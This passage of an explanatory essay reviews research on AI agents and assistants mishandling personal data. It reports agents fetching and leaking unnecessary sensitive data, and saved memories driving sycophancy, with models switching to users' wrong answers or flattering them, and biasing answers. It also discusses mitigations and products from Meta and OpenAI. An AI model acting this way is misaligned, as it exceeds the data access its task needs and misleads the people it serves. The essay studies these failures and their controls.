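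Agents protected data that look sensitive better than data that look ordinary. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Data that look harmless, like the marketing addresses in CRIF's credit scores, can still do a lot of harm in another domain.

### What agents read without disclosing

An agent can read far more data than it passes on. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 1,182 cases in which a person had defined the minimum data each task required. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory results. It can request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contains a national identity number and home address.

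All ten agents in the test sometimes fetched data they didn't need. The share of cases in which this happened ranged from 7% for a small Llama model, which completed only 54% of the tasks, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 86%. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched unnecessary data more often, but GPT-5.1 also completed 86% and fetched unnecessary data in only 21% of cases. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

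Benchmarks of improper disclosure, including those for current agents, can't show whether extra data changed what an assistant was pursuing. A model bases its answer on everything in the prompt, so an assistant could recommend a more expensive phone contract because of someone's spending without revealing any detail of that spending. Benchmarks that check only outgoing messages would miss this influence.

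### When memories change the answer

Studies of long-term memory come closer to measuring a shift. Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, often as a plain list. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), the model must then infer which notes are relevant.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where the saved notes included irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life. For instance, an assistant that remembers someone's trouble with school exams might blame stress for a new medical symptom. A model failed a question if an irrelevant note clearly affected at least one of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model.

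They had searched for questions that caused failures, so these rates are also higher than users would normally experience. As a control, they gave the models notes taken from other test cases, and failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. The failures therefore depended on the particular notes, not just on a general tendency to bring up personal details.

The other 200 questions on possible failures tested for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The median failure rate was 98%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the questions. Turning off the memories substantially reduced the failures.

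Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared a complete record of a conversation with notes on the same conversation. They simulated chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question on that subject. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 was right 95% of the time without a chat. The table shows how often it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one after a chat.

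| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched to the user's answer |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% |
| Notes from the memory system Zep | 18.1% |
| Notes from the memory system MemOS | 34.3% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 41.2% |

The notes did more harm than the conversation, though they contained less information. Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. In a related test, Mem0's rate hardly fell when the assistant had pushed back, but it dropped from 42% to 7% when the user had also accepted the correction. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rates were at most 4%.

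Memory can also affect an assistant's recommendations and its answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where a user's favourite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications. In a preliminary test on factual questions, adding a note that pointed to a wrong answer cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56% to 40%. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem, in which an assistant applies a user's saved preferences to messages for other people where those preferences don't belong.

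All these tests use invented users, but for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a profile based on a student's conversations, and checked whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. Profiles made the answers more agreeable by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

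Llama 4 Scout did become more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves. Its agreeableness also rose by 15% when it received a synthetic conversation unrelated to the student. Some of the effect may therefore come from having a long conversation in the prompt, whatever its topic.

In these studies, the answer to the third question of the three-part test is fairly clearly yes, because memories moved the assistants' answers away from accuracy or honest advice. The answer to the first is yes where the notes come from another part of the user's life, as in the first set of questions from Pulipaka and colleagues. The second remains open because these results don't show whether the memories raised ratings, though people may well rate an assistant more highly when it remembers them and agrees with them.

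Many of the tests also planted a mistaken belief, whereas purchase histories and medical records are mostly accurate. A closer test would give an agent the same few hundred shopping requests twice, with and without access to the user's past purchases. The evaluator would record how often users accept the recommendations, the kind of number a company would track. Independent advisers who don't know whether the agent had access would rate how well each recommendation meets the user's needs, given its price. If access raised acceptance but lowered the advisers' ratings, the answer to all three questions would be yes.

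### Controls and what they cost

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told agents to avoid unnecessary sensitive data, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched such data fell from 48% to 36%, and GPT-5.1's share fell from 21% to 12%. Every agent they tested still fetched such data more than half as often as before. In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, instructions to protect privacy made models share either almost everything or almost nothing. Labels inside the data are no more reliable. Five of the ten agents Zhang and colleagues tested disclosed more under later questioning when the data carried a confidentiality warning, although the cases with warnings were different from those without.

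Pulipaka and colleagues tried filtering the memories before they reached the model. One filter used a second language model to select relevant memories. The other kept only memories that were close enough in meaning to the question. The table gives average failure rates.

| Filter | Irrelevant notes affect the answer | Sycophancy | Useful notes missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
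| Selection by a second model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |

The strict filter solves the problem by turning memory off almost entirely. The second model is more realistic, but it barely reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's opinion on a subject looks relevant to a question about that subject.

Changing how a system writes its notes may offer a better tradeoff. Bensal and colleagues found that keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or saving a summary instead of isolated statements, substantially reduced sycophancy. The modified system also recalled facts at least as well as existing memory systems.

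Another option is to give an agent only the data its task needs. In the laboratory example, a tool that offered only the two relevant fields would withhold the identity number and address, and the agent could still complete the task. The same is true of every case by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent chooses between fields, because they checked that the narrow request was sufficient. These tests don't show what problems this limit would cause in a real workplace, where someone has to predict what each task needs and will sometimes be wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the people responsible for a workflow should set its limits with a privacy reviewer or another expert, and send unclear cases to a person.

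Software can also track where information came from and block unsuitable flows. *Privacy Conductor* would enforce contextual integrity in the system that retrieves documents, so that protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. This check is useful but may not be enough, because the eventual recipient may still be unknown when an agent opens a file. The software would also have to check the outgoing message.

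Label creep, already a problem for Meta's purpose-based access control, would be worse here. Once a model has read a confidential document, any sentence it writes could depend on that document. In the recruitment example, a strict tracker would block the whole update to the hiring manager, even if it contained only an interview date. A looser tracker would have to judge whether the update reveals anything from the background check, which again requires a model that understands context. Storing the background check and the interview notes in separate files would avoid much of this, but only if the agent didn't open the file with the background check.

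Developers could also train models to take context into account. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest penalising inappropriate use of memory during training. Zhang and colleagues credit privacy training for the commercial models more often withholding data they had fetched, but they infer this from comparing models that differ in many other ways. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), however, reports that a model trained to be more helpful may start to include stored details unprompted where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers would therefore need to repeat an assistant's privacy tests after retraining it, even if they retrained it for an unrelated reason.

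### Products that join domains

Companies have begun to connect assistants to data from other domains, and to use what people tell assistants in other products. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose adverts and recommendations on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. More than a billion people used the assistant every month, according to PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*. Meta said the change would improve its recommendations.

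Someone who talks to Meta's AI assistant about hiking can expect more adverts and posts about hiking. Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Excluding subjects has the weakness that Gillis found in mortgage data, where ordinary facts revealed the excluded ones. For example, repeated requests for sugar-free recipes may reveal that a person has diabetes, even if they never mention their health.

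In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the FTC to suspend the advertising. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act's limit on combining data could require Meta to get users' consent.

This is clearly function creep, but the advertising system's objective is still to predict what people will respond to, so it has not yet undergone a chosen shift. Such a shift is more likely in the assistant. If Meta can link conversations with later purchases, it can measure how much money each kind of reply brings in, and could train the assistant to increase that amount. An expert quoted by Roytburg (2025) in Fortune expects the next step to be chatbots designed to keep people talking. That would be a chosen shift if the advertising data made the new target measurable, but none of these reports shows that Meta has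 made such a shift.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched on 7 January 2026, lets people connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal to the chatbot, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* suggests uses such as preparing for a doctor's appointment and comparing insurance options based on the care a person has used.

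According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health*, the company would not train its main models on health conversations and would keep health chats, files and memories separate from the rest of ChatGPT. The first boundary helps prevent a shift learned in training, but it doesn't affect how records in the prompt influence an answer. The second addresses that influence more directly, because a diagnosis can't affect career advice if the assistant doesn't have it.

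The second boundary, which OpenAI presented as a main feature at launch, may have changed within a year. A later help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, describes a new Health tab and a separate project that holds chats from the original version. It says this project "retains the segmented controls" of the old version, so its memories can't affect chats elsewhere. The wording suggests that the new tab doesn't separate data in quite the same way.

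ChatGPT Health doesn't look like a chosen shift either, since medical records are relevant to health questions and the product's stated purpose hasn't changed. The insurance comparisons deserve the closest attention, because a policy that is good for the customer may not be the most profitable one for a company that sells or advertises policies. An evaluator could request the same comparison with and without the medical records, then have an independent broker check which recommended policy suits the person better.
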